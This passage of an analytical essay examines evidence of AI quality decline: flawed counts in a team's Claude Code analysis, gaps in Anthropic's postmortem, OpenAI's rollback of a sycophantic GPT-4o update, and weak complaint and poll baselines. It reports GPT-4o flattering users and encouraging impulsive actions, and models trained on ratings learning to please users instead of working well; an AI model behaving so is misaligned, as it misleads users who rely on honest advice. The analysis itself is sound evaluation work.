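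Claude Opus 4.6, the main model under study, wrote the analysis. Its counts therefore needed checking, though this authorship alone does not invalidate them. The total given for the script's activations is 173, but the counts by category add up to 149 and the counts by day add up to 176. A reported 642% increase in how often the user wrote "simplest" is based on about 3 uses before 8 March and 18 after.

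The evidence for another claim, that Anthropic had begun to ration reasoning according to load, comes mostly from two hours of the day with little data. After 8 March, the estimated length of the model's reasoning varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day, compared with 2.6-fold before. But the highest value, at 1 a.m., is based on 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next highest, at 6 a.m., on 50. Without those two hours, the variation is 2.6-fold, the same as before.

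### What the postmortem leaves unexplained

Two of Anthropic's three causes fit the symptoms in the team's analysis, though InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that all three align closely with them. The lower effort setting came four days before the period in which interruptions tripled, and the deletion bug arrived early in the period in which they doubled again. The word limit took effect 15 days after the logs end, so it can't explain anything in them.

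The decline also began too early for the three changes to have started it. File reads per edit halved from 6.3 in the first week of February to 3.2 in the last, before any of the changes, and halved again to 1.6 by the week of 30 March.

The team had posted its analysis as an issue, or problem report, on GitHub. Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, replied there with a possible cause for the February decline, and repeated the answer on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on 9 February, it made "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason, the default. The new model and the new default both changed the system, so the decline could be drift that Anthropic regards as an improvement. But daily tool calls by the team that posted the analysis also roughly quadrupled in mid-February, and the logs aren't enough to separate the effects of that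 increase from those of Anthropic's changes.

In the reply, bcherny rejected the analysis's central claim that the model reasoned less once Anthropic began to hide its reasoning from users, saying that the change affected only the display. The team's own estimates support that. The typical block of reasoning was about 560 characters long in the first days of March, when nearly all of it was still visible, and about 600 after 12 March, when none was. Shorter reasoning also doesn't explain why interruptions rose so much in March, because most of the shortening had happened by late February.

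The analysis's author answered that the problem persisted at maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. If so, neither default was the whole cause. bcherny later read five transcripts from another user and wrote that those sessions had all run at high effort, yet the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts. This pointed to a fault in adaptive thinking, which Anthropic was investigating. The user then switched adaptive thinking off and still reported poor results. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so it is unclear whether adaptive thinking was a fourth fault.

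### Ratings that rose while behaviour got worse

In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT worse, although users seemed to like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version of GPT-4o began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

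OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users, whose ratings and usage looked favourable. Most of OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked favourable, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and completed the release on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

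OpenAI compared users of the old and new versions over the same period, which is a strong way to find out whether users like a new version but can't show whether they are right to like it. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A correction rate could have been misleading in the same way, because a system that disagrees less gives its users fewer occasions to object. Suppose users describe 300 bad plans. The old version objects to 200 of them, and half of those users reply that it is wrong, which a judge may log as 100 corrections. The sycophantic version objects to only 50 and gets 25 corrections. Corrections fall by three quarters, while the number of bad plans the system doesn't object to rises from 100 to 250. The reopen rate might not have helped either, since someone who quits a job on bad advice may never return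 to the conversation.

If a system became more sycophantic, the share of unsupported challenges it gives in to would be the most likely of the measures defined earlier to rise. Someone would still have to read a sample of conversations in which no user objected, because many sycophantic answers involve no challenge.

OpenAI's use of ratings in training raises a separate concern. A system trained to avoid thumbs-down clicks can learn to please users instead of doing better work, and the clicks are then no longer an independent check. Corrections would have the same problem if an operator trained its system to avoid them.

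### Complaints and polls without a baseline

The volume of public complaints is weak evidence of degradation by itself, because people complain about AI systems all the time. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) provides a rough baseline from about 668,000 Reddit posts written between October 2022 and December 2025. An AI classifier labelled 38% of posts about AI systems negative and 20% positive.

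The baseline also changes over time. The negative share for OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while Anthropic's fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025. The three infrastructure bugs came near the end of that decline, so a year-on-year comparison of complaints would have made Anthropic's models look better than the year before. Opinion also shifts for reasons other than answer quality. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that politics and views of the company shaped the discussion of xAI's Grok-3.

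Reader polls have a similar weakness. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports that over 60% of more than 1,200 voters thought Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Just under 20% said it hadn't, 14.6% were unsure and 5.6% didn't use it. The voters chose to take part, and the site had already covered complaints about Gemini getting "dumber", so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 3 points, doesn't apply. The four answers account for all the votes, so the poll apparently had no option for saying that Gemini had improved.

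There is also no earlier poll to compare the Gemini result with. If 60% of readers would say the same of any assistant in any month, the result is not evidence of a decline. Asking the same question about several assistants every month would show whether Gemini's figure is unusual. A fixed test can also provide a baseline, as LiveNerf did for Claude Opus 5.5, finding no detectable change.

One of Walker's readers claimed that Gemini's answers had become less comprehensive by a factor of about five. This claim is easier to check, because anyone with saved answers from the previous year could resend the same requests and at least compare the lengths.

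Specific complaints can also help find a fault. Anthropic credits its 2026 fixes to users who sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.
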